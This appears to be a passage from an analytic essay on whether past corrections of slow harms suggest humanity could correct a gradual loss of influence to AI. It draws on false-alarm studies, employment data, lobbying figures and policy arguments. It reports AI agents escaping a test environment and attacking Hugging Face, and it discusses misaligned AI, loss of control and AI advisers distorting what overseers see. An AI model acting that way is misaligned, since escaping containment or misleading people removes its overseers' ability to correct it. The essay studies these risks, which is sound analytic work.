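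Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second volume, filled this gap. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as unnecessary regulation, and counted a case as a false alarm only if it passed two tests:

1. A government had acted to reduce the suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label.
2. Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist.

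Only four cases passed. About a third turned out to be real risks, among them acid rain, which critics had called harmless. The evidence on another third was still uncertain. The rest failed for other reasons, such as never having led to regulation. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was a false alarm, but it did not count because no government restricted the vaccine.

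One of the four was the American swine flu program of 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill that January with a virus similar to the 1918 pandemic virus, and one died. One government adviser suggested making a vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The government instead set out to vaccinate the whole population, at a cost of $135 million, and reached about 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the program led to some deaths. The other false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiating food and a decision to plant extra corn because of an expected crop disease.

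Hansen and Tickner's evidence supports the claim that critics of regulation have named few clear examples of false alarms, which is narrower than their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The 88 cases are a list of complaints rather than a sample of decisions, so four out of 88 is not the error rate of regulators. The count also depends on how one treats the undecided cases. If half of them turned out to be harmless and met the other test, there would be nearly twenty false alarms.

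Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, made a similar objection to an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but argued that the criteria were questionable and led the reviewers to label many highly uncertain risks as real. Maynard had raised a deeper difficulty in his review of the first volume. Once a government bans something, people stop using it, so there may never be evidence that it was safe.

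### Harms that leave nobody to record them

Survivorship bias is stronger when a harm can destroy the people or institutions that would record it. Suppose 1,000 isolated societies each face a slow harm that will wipe them out unless they correct it. Whether 900 societies succeed or only 100, every surviving historian can truthfully write that their society has corrected every harm of this kind so far. An unbroken record of survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

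Philosophers disagree about how much this selection weakens the evidence from our own society's survival. Some treat a historian's existence as evidence for a high survival rate, because a historian is more likely to exist if 90% of societies survive than if 10% do. Others reply that historians could not have observed their own society's destruction, so they can learn nothing from its absence. Neither view implies that slow harms that destroy societies are common, because the selection only removes or weakens some of the reassuring evidence.

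The point also applies fully only when nobody is left to study what happened. When a single society collapses, its neighbours may describe the collapse and archaeologists can study the ruins. None of the five corrected harms could have wiped out every historian, so this effect does not distort their histories. It matters when someone uses those histories to predict the outcome of a harm that could leave no historians.

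Institutions can stop recording a harm long before the affected population dies out. If a harm weakened the statistical offices that measured it, the figures would become patchy or stop, and later researchers might mistake missing data for improvement. Unlike total destruction, this kind of breakdown leaves traces, such as a survey that ends abruptly or an agency that loses its staff.

### What a fair sample would need

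Geddes recommends identifying all the cases to which a theory should apply and, if there are too many to study, choosing from them at random. For slow harms, the simplest starting point is a list of warnings rather than outcomes. Researchers could list every warning of gradual damage published in a fixed set of medical journals and parliamentary records between, say, 1900 and 1980, draw 200 at random, and find out what happened next. This would resemble the cohort study of British doctors, which recorded who smoked before anyone knew who would get cancer.

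Researchers would have to decide in advance what makes a warning credible and how large a fall counts as a correction. Otherwise they might call a warning credible because it turned out to be right. They would then sort the warnings into false alarms, harms prevented early, harms corrected after a known lag, harms still continuing, and losses nobody can reverse. The people who assign these labels should not know which theory the study is testing.

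The researchers would also have to allow for how long people have had to correct each harm. Suppose 20 of the harms date from before 1960 and 20 from after 2000, and people have corrected 12 of the older ones and 2 of the newer. The overall rate is 35%, but the rate among harms that have had more than sixty years is 60%. A fairer measure would be the share corrected within twenty, forty or sixty years of the warning, counting for each period only harms whose warnings are at least that old.

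Cases don't always have to be chosen at random. Geddes gives the sociologist Theda Skocpol some credit for comparing the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions with Prussia and Japan, which faced serious military threats but had no revolution. A historian of slow harms could similarly pair each harm that was corrected with one that looked similar at the start but wasn't.

Even a careful sample of warnings would miss harms that nobody noticed in time to warn about, and harms in countries where people could not publish warnings freely. Both gaps would probably make the correction rate look too high.

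## Whether losing influence to AI would weaken those who correct harms

The main objection to premise 4 of the argument from precedent is that losing influence to AI would differ from earlier harms, because people need influence to correct any harm. Kulveit and colleagues write that the process "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction". Leaded gasoline harmed millions of American children, but it did not stop courts from hearing cases or adults from voting. Cigarette makers delayed reform for decades, but researchers could still publish and states could still sue.

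### How people could lose their leverage

Their argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
3. AI that replaced people's work would remove much of that need, and would make deliberate steering less effective too.
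4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI would pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Whoever gains power in one system can use it to reduce people's influence over the others.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens to them. They might even struggle to get food and shelter.

A strike puts more pressure on a government that needs the taxes on people's work. If those taxes supply 80% of its revenue and half the workforce stops working, the government loses 40% of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If AI companies pay most of the tax and people's work supplies only 10%, the same strike costs the government 5% of its revenue, and it can easily wait for the strike to end.

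People also have influence as customers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour has received about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies make what ordinary people want because they have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, that money would go elsewhere, and companies would make what its new recipients wanted.

Harmful ideas have tended to limit themselves, since a community whose beliefs badly damaged its members usually lost out to its rivals. An ideology that AI systems produced and spread could survive without healthy believers. Governments face a limit too, because even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders, as automated weapons and surveillance systems would not.

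The obvious remedies can shift the problem from one system to another. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on the government for their living, while the government depends much less on them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution makes people's welfare depend more on a state that has less reason to serve them, though they do not conclude that it is a mistake.

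### Evidence from oil states and pensioners

Kulveit and colleagues' main real-world example is the *rentier state*, a country whose government gets most of its income from sources such as oil instead of taxes on its people. They say that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position.

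The example makes the mechanism plausible but does not show how strong it is. Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, but it was already one when it found the oil, and it still taxes its people heavily, so its government still depends on them. The comparison could understate the danger, because oil states still need people to run their ministries and police forces.

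Pensioners show that people can keep political influence after the economy stops needing their work. They do little paid work, but governments in rich democracies are careful not to cut their pensions, largely because pensioners vote. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and human officials count their votes and carry out the results. Nobody has seen what happens when almost everyone is in the pensioners' position.

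### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed another gradual route to catastrophe. She distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, from "accumulative" ones. In her accumulative scenario, as Jedlička summarises it, AI causes many lesser harms, including manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Together they weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Similarly, a city with understaffed hospitals and an unreliable power grid might cope with each problem separately, then fail when a storm strains both at once.

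*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) (*Dimensional Characterization*) treats both ideas under the heading of gradual loss of control, but they have different implications for reform. Many of the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario would be visible. A cyberattack has a date and victims, so it could prompt new laws, much as the London smog did. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe could unfold without a disaster. Crime could fall and public services could improve while citizens lost their say in how the government worked.

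Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, note that Kasirzadeh's account still relies largely on hostile actors such as cyberattackers. They worry more about companies and other organisations using AI to pursue their ordinary interests, a concern closer to that of Kulveit and colleagues.

### The means of correction

The past reforms relied on several different means of correction, and AI could weaken each in its own way:

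| Means of correction | Part it played in an earlier case | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes and unions | Steelmakers supported compensation laws partly because they feared militant workers | Employers could replace strikers |
| Votes and protest | Public pressure led to the inquiry behind Britain's Clean Air Act | Governments could ignore voters at less cost and stop protests early |
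| Courts and juries | A federal court upheld limits on lead in gasoline | Laws could become too complex for people to use without AI |
| Independent science | Hospital studies linked smoking to lung cancer | Researchers could come to rely on AI whose work they cannot check |

The first three entries in the last column follow Kulveit and colleagues, who say that similar arguments apply to research but do not develop them.

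Strikes are the most exposed, because they work only by withholding labour. A court can hear a case from someone who is not economically useful, but it relies on officials to obey its rulings and could lose its power if they stopped. The four means would therefore probably not fail at the same time, and one that survived might protect the others. For instance, a court could overturn a law that restricted protest.

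People might lose influence before AI replaced them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If these teams win business but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people still nominally do it. For example, a safety inspector might sign reports that an AI system has drafted. She stops being an independent check if the system gives her a distorted picture of the factory and she cannot tell, though relying on good advice would not weaken her judgement.

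### What tobacco shows

Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as an example of economic power influencing both government policy and culture. The example is accurate, but they do not discuss how smoking then declined for decades, even though the industry kept much of its wealth and political influence.

Tobacco companies' power in one system spread to others, but it did not keep growing until nobody could resist it. The companies never controlled the British researchers who linked smoking to lung cancer or the state governments that later sued them.

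The tobacco case counts against a stronger claim than the one Kulveit and colleagues make, which is only that we should not assume the economy, culture and the state will keep one another in check. It also does not test their claim about people being needed, because cigarettes did not make workers or soldiers replaceable, and the companies still needed customers, who could quit. The case shows that people can beat a rich industry while they have their usual leverage, but not what would happen if they lost it.

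### Whether people would resist in time

Jedlička's objection that these scenarios leave out organised resistance is a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, which they expect AI to make less effective, and regulation, which they expect firms to look for ways around. They and Jedlička disagree mostly about whether resistance would come early enough.

Jedlička has a good argument that people might act before they lose their influence. Expectations about advanced AI can change politics before the AI exists, a break in social life that he calls a "social singularity". A warning about losing influence could then help prevent the loss by getting people to act while employers and governments still need them. He also notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers displaced by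 machines. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use. Their success also fits the opposing argument, because the strike would probably have failed if the studios could already have replaced them.

He also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union, with its stronger worker protections, may absorb job losses better than the United States. If so, people in one country could keep their influence and show others how to do the same. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that limit AI will instead fall behind, and that the most powerful economies will be those whose people have the least say.

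Jedlička makes a smooth, unopposed slide into disempowerment look unlikely, but he does not show that resistance would succeed. He says that a government that suppresses an uprising can become more secure. He also warns that past self-correction may reflect survivorship bias, and that people could lose control permanently.

### Whether those in charge would lose power too

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post presented as rough notes, accepts that most people might lose influence but doubts that everyone would. It argues that if wages disappear, income would go to the human owners of capital, who could have trustworthy AI invest for them and would still shape culture as rich customers. It also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power, when truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them coordinate.

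This reasoning assumes that nobody relies on seriously *misaligned* AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The post describes the disempowerment of all humans without misalignment as about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, a guess based on personal judgement rather than calculation.

In the comments, the paper's authors reply that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has little say over the money it collects. Another commenter objects that the British kings' loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne.

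The paper has a better reply about property. Someone who loses her savings can earn them back if employers still want her work, but someone who lives entirely on investments depends on the state to protect those investments. Leaders might also knowingly trade away the future. One author imagines someone accepting a century of wealth and power in return for letting an AI system take over afterwards.

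The post makes a good case that some people would keep power, but that is not enough to support the argument from precedent. Lead and tobacco reforms went against the interests of powerful companies and succeeded because people outside those companies could force change. If a few dozen people controlled AI and no longer needed anyone else, they could still correct a harm that bothered them, but no one else could force them to correct one that didn't.

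The post also suggests waiting, since a gradual problem should become easier to understand as it develops and AI could help solve it. This is close to the argument from precedent, and it assumes that the people who understand the problem will still be able to act. When the post tries to build the strongest case for the opposite view, it imagines developers no longer offering truthful AI on certain topics because it makes them look bad. Its writer found that case more convincing than expected, though still not very likely.

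### Control without doing the work

People can hand work to AI without losing control of the result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A client who knows no law can still control her case if she can tell when her lawyer is serving her badly and can replace him.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence on AI is not enough, so a country could automate most of its government without disempowering its people, as long as they could still challenge decisions and change the system. On this view, whether independent correctors survive matters more than how much work AI does.

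Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has raised the possibility that each person could have an AI system that faithfully represented them and managed their assets. This might help with the problem Olson identified, that large groups struggle to organise. Take again a million people who would each gain $100 from a safety rule, and suppose a $5 million campaign would get it passed. Their AI systems could agree that each person will pay $5 only if all the others do. Nobody could then benefit without paying, and each person would end up $95 better off.

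In practice, a single refusal would block that agreement, and a looser condition would let some people avoid paying. The companies opposing the rule would also have capable AI. One of the paper's authors replied to Greenblatt's point with the example of an arms race between small states, each with its own loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate peace or race to make threats they could not withdraw. The author was unsure which would happen, and said it depended on whether such problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together.

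Faithful representatives also cannot give their clients bargaining power they lack. The same author compared people to monkeys in a valuable forest, with honest human agents representing them. Even if the agents did everything right, the monkeys might lose the forest to richer bidders.

### Slow adoption and ordinary policymaking

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the speed of the process more than its direction. A new AI ability affects the economy only after companies build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, expects the transformation to take decades. He and Kapoor also expect people to remain in control of important decisions, because organisations usually require a system to perform well on less important tasks first.

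That last point answers worries about unreliable AI better than worries about gradual disempowerment, in which AI gains authority because it passes such tests. In 2025 the two wrote that they had not yet seen AI adopted rapidly for consequential tasks, and called the adoption rate a key figure to watch. They accepted that regulation would be harder if AI spread too quickly for officials to respond.

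*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, recommends building resilience by protecting the free press and fair labour markets, preventing the concentration of power, and giving government more technical expertise. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says they should have made clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse risks. Several of these measures would directly protect the people and institutions that correct harms, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to become weaker.

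In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience requires only better "normal" policymaking, but concede that the United States is not good at it because too many people can block a decision and procedures have multiplied. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and auditing. The essay mainly discusses cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the government has a clear interest in stopping the attacker. Its reluctance to prepare even for those threats suggests it would be less willing to address a harm that might benefit the people in charge.

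### Which premises survive

The claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them still holds, although need is not the whole explanation, since institutions also serve pensioners, who no longer work. AI would remove this need only if it replaced most human work, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt will happen soon. But strikes could lose much of their force well before then, since an employer only has to replace the workers who are on strike.

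The claim that power spreads from one system to another holds only as a tendency, since tobacco companies used their power this way for decades and still lost. The claim that all humans would end up disempowered is the least secure, because it requires even the people who control AI to lose power through misalignment, poor coordination or their own choices.

The objection to the argument from precedent requires only that the people who correct harms weaken before they act, not that last claim. Defenders of the argument can answer that people would act while their votes, courts and unions still worked, as Jedlička thinks they might. But the five past corrections are poor evidence for this, because the reformers in those cases did not have to win before losing the means to do so.

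## AI-driven disempowerment compared with past slow harms, feature by feature

To act while their votes, courts and unions still work, people must be able to tell that their influence is shrinking. Premise 4 of the argument from precedent assumes they could tell, because a loss of influence to AI would share enough of the features that made past harms correctable. There is some evidence from 2025 and 2026 on most of those features. Two others, speed and reversibility, mattered less for past harms but could determine whether a loss of influence to AI can be corrected.

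### Measurement

William Farr had death registers and researchers studying lead poisoning had blood samples, but there is no comparable record of lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose several new indicators but give no values for them, and they admit that many of the systems they want to measure have no outside reference point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but only as shorthand for discussing the idea.

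One proposed indicator is AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. That share depends on the price of AI as well as on how much work AI does. Suppose a law firm earns $10 million a year and pays $1 million for AI that does half of its legal work. AI's share, measured by payments, is 10%. If competition between AI companies halves the price, the share falls to 5%, although the firm relies on AI as much as before.

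The share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI is closer to what we want to know, but it is hard to define. A loan officer who accepts 98% of an AI system's recommendations may be deferring to it or may agree with it. An auditor could find out by mixing a hundred bad recommendations in with the real ones and counting how many the officer catches. If she catches only five, rather than ninety, she is no longer the one making the decisions.

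Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand the law. This is the weakest of the three because legislators can write complicated laws without AI, and AI might help citizens understand them.

Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for so long that a large fall would stand out. It would be a sign that people had lost economic leverage, even if they lived well on investments or government payments. But the fall might come late, because a company can hand decisions to AI while still paying its staff.

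The share of American firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. This measure counts a firm that uses AI to tidy up its emails the same as one that lets AI choose its suppliers.

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has published a figure closer to a share of decisions. It said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The figure covers one unusual company, which used its own models to make the ratings. As with Robert Kehoe's research on lead, outsiders have to rely on figures from an interested party.

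A harm can be corrected even when it is poorly measured. The EPA limited lead in gasoline before there was any national survey of blood lead. But the EPA knew what such a survey would need to measure, and nobody has settled what to measure for human influence.

### Victims

Young workers are the most likely identifiable victims so far. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others.

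The gap on the same measure was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, so there is no sign of mass job loss.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the update, adds that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the choice of method.

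The main rival explanation for the decline in junior hiring is remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, so a study of either factor alone may pick up the effect of the other. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both into the same model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* adds that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release.

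Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap persists after they control for remote work. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them, a pattern that remote work would not obviously produce. Their study measures the number of people employed, while Lambert and Schindler's measures the mix of new hires and uses data that stop in 2025. The Yale Budget Lab has found no meaningful change in job turnover or the length of unemployment in exposed occupations, according to Fortune (2026). AI may explain part of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

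Even if AI explains the whole fall in young people's employment, the victims are hard to identify, because employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. A graduate whose application fails will rarely learn whether AI is doing the work she would have done. As with deaths from the London smog, the totals show that people were harmed but not which people. This makes correction harder, though some past harms were corrected without identifiable victims.

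### Opposition

AI companies, like tobacco companies, spend heavily on politics. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia each spent a record amount on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The watchdog group POGO puts their total at about $7.5 million, while the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. Earlier in the year, six large AI and technology companies employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026).

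Groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent heavily on the November 2026 elections to Congress, contrary to an AI safety campaigner's claim to Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, a group backed partly by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million supporting candidates who wanted stricter AI rules. Leading the Future, backed by venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and other technology investors, spent at least $54 million on the other side. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but many of them were in safe seats.

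Employees also had some influence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give the same again, but he backed out of the second donation after the company's staff protested. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

The politics of AI look better for reform than the early politics of tobacco did. The industry is divided, as refiners eventually were over lead, and the public is already worried. But opponents of a law have an advantage in Congress, because a bill must pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto.

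The split may also matter less for gradual disempowerment than for other AI risks. NDTV Profit describes both groups as unabashed promoters of AI. They disagree about how strictly to regulate it, and a company can support strict safety rules while selling systems that replace workers. Everyone who saves time or money by using AI would also oppose measures to keep people in important roles. These opponents would be scattered, like the householders who wanted to keep their coal fires.

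### Control points

Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models or design the chips that run them. In that respect, AI looks more like leaded gasoline than coal smoke. But Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that controlling these companies would achieve much less than their small number suggests. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the best, partly because of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that because the gap is so small, American controls on chip exports are not very effective at keeping dangerous capabilities out of wide use. To keep advanced AI from spreading, a government would need to license new models and restrict open-weight ones, which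 they think would give it too much power.

The argument about criminals and hostile states getting hold of dangerous AI also applies to slower harms. A downloaded model stays usable for years, which makes it more like old lead paint than leaded gasoline. Governments still keep some control over heavy users, because they need chips and electricity.

Regulating developers would also not cover most of the decisions that matter. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that humanity has no central authority and could lose control through many small delegations that each make sense to the people involved. A rule for six AI companies does not determine whether a hospital keeps enough doctors to check its AI system's diagnoses.

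### What it costs to keep people in a role

Refiners could raise octane without lead, and households could heat their homes without smoky coal. The equivalent for AI is to keep people doing the work, which is always possible but may be expensive. Suppose an insurer handles a million claims a year and can process each one for $50 with human staff or $20 with AI. Keeping its staff would cost an extra $30 million a year. If its rivals switch to AI and cut their prices, it may also lose its customers.

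A law could require every insurer to have a person decide each claim. All of them would then pay the extra $30, so none would lose business to the others. Regulation similarly protected refiners who had already invested in making low-lead gasoline. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more such a rule costs, the more reason companies have to evade it. An insurer could employ one person to approve thousands of AI decisions a day and claim to be complying.

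Countries have a harder time limiting AI because no government above them can make their rivals adopt the same limits. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

A tax could reduce the difference in cost. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use and argues that governments should do so before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. A tax of $10 per claim would cut the insurer's extra cost from $30 to $20. Like any other limit, the tax would work less well if other countries did not adopt it.

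For now, people and AI often work well together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to complement their own work. As long as a person with AI does better than AI alone, an employer loses nothing by keeping the person. People who expect gradual disempowerment doubt that this advantage will last.

### Speed

The five past harms took between 23 and about 130 years to halve after the first credible warning. AI capabilities change much faster. Between 2023 and 2024, AI systems went from solving 4.4% to 71.7% of the problems in a set of software-engineering tests, according to figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. Such tests are easier than a programmer's whole job.

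Adoption is slower. If the share of American firms using AI keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, it will take nearly five years to go from 22% to 50%. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, and a firm that uses AI does not necessarily depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the deeper changes to take decades. Even so, half of firms could be using AI in far less than 23 years.

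*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) summarises the view that new technologies normally go through an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as happened in American meatpacking and coal mining. Coal mining is a discouraging example because federal inspection of mines began only in 1941, 34 years after the Monongah explosion.

Thompson also describes the opposite view, that AI will soon be able to improve itself, with each model building a better one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of this at 60% by 2028. If that happens, past rates of adoption may be a poor guide to future ones, although even a much better AI system would still face the same delays in hospitals, courts and purchasing departments.

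The date of the first credible warning is also debatable. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that described a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Counting from that essay, correction would come in 2042 if it took as long as the shortest past lag, 23 years, and in 2074 if it took as long as smoking's, 55 years. Another researcher they cite, Andrew Critch, guesses there is a 40% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI between 2030 and 2040, in a way that leads to extinction. Many researchers would put the chance far lower. But if he is right about the dates, even a correction as fast as the one for road safety would come too late.

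### Reversibility

Individuals often could not recover from the past harms, but society could still change course. A loss of influence might be harder to undo.

One reason is that fewer people may become skilled at their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish knowledge people can learn from books from knowledge they gain through practice. AI seems to compete most with book knowledge, which is mainly what new graduates have. If those graduates aren't hired, they may not gain the practical knowledge they would have built up over the next twenty years. Kulveit and colleagues add that just expecting automation can discourage people from training for a job and employers from paying for the training.

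A profession that trains 1,000 people a year, each of whom works for 30 years, has 30,000 members. If it trains nobody for ten years, 20,000 remain. If it then resumes training 1,000 a year, the total stays at 20,000 for two decades, because 1,000 older members still retire each year. It returns to 30,000 only thirty years after training resumes. It could recover faster by training more people, if enough experienced members were left to teach them.

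Institutions can become dependent in a similar way. If a tax office loses all the staff who know how to check an assessment themselves, a later government can pass a law requiring human review but will have no one to carry it out.

AI-driven disempowerment may be easier to reverse than past slow harms in some ways. People can switch off software far more easily than they can get lead out of soil, and AI could help teach lost skills. Some organisations will keep human staff, by choice or because the law requires it, and others could learn from them. Whether this is enough to reverse the harm depends mostly on how early people change course.

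### Triggering events

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Infobae, OpenAI called it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August. On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta signed a White House agreement on internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. The agreement is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and privacy. Axios reports that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

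A reader who trusts the precedents could reasonably find the speed of the White House agreement encouraging. It came within three months, while Britain took three and a half years to pass the Clean Air Act, but a voluntary agreement is much easier to reach than a law.

But the break-in was a sudden harm, with a date, a known culprit and a victim that could complain. The London smog was sudden too, and it led to a law against everyday smoke because it was an extreme case of the same pollution. An AI break-in is not an extreme case of a government no longer needing its citizens. An outside auditor checking whether agents can escape from a test would have no reason to examine how much the government still depends on its citizens.

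Sudden harms may distract from slow ones. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments rush from one visible emergency to the next while people's role in the economy shrinks unnoticed. The scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but the Monongah explosion likewise got far more attention than the scattered accidents that together killed more miners.

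### Three kinds of lost influence

"Disempowerment" covers several changes that might not happen together, and some would be much easier to correct than others. Job loss is the change most like past harms, because payroll records can show it within months and people who lose their jobs can protest and vote. The main difficulty is that millions of employers make the decisions.

Deference to AI advice is harder to notice than job loss. *Who's in Charge?* treats deference as distinct from disempowerment, since people can sensibly rely on a good adviser. The danger is that the advice gradually changes what they want. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognise a loss of economic or political power, but that a cultural loss is hidden from them because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge it. This is probably too strong, since people complain about the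 effects of television and social media on their own habits. Deference also has a better control point than job loss, because a few companies design the most widely used chatbots.

A state's declining dependence on its citizens falls somewhere in between. The fiscal part would be easy to measure, because the state's budget would show how much of its revenue came from taxes on people's work. But the people with the most power to correct the decline would be those who gained from it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* compares such a state to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which rely on oil revenue, and says most of their citizens are in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, a high-income country. A government that does not need its people's taxes can still pay them well, which may make them slower to object to losing political influence.

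The entries in the table are judgements, and those for AI could change quickly.

| Feature | Past slow harms | Job loss | Deference to AI advice | State less dependent on citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome | Mostly | Yes, but the cause is disputed | Only with special tests | Partly, from tax revenue |
| Identifiable victims | Sometimes | Some, but not people who were never hired | Rarely | No |
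| Main opposition | Concentrated in some cases, scattered in others | AI companies and employers | AI companies and satisfied users | People in power |
| Control point | Often | Weak | Fairly good | Yes, but those who benefit control it |
| Affordable substitute | Usually | Yes, while people add something to AI | Often | Unclear |
| Speed | Decades | Possibly years | Possibly years | Probably slower than job loss |
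| Society can reverse it | Yes | Slowly | Uncertain | While votes still count |
| Triggering event | Sometimes | Possible, such as mass layoffs | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Independent corrector | Yes | Yes, though strikes lose force | Weaker if correctors rely on the same advice | Most at risk |
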